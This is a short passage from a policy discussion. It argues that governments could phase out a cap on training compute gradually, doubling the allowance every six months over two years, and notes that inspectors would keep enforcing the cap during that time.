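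Governments could avoid the jump by lifting the limit gradually. If they doubled the computing power allowed for a training run every six months, developers would need two years to use up a 16-fold surplus of chips. Inspectors would have to keep enforcing the limit for those two years, when a forbidden training run would need fewer chips than ever.
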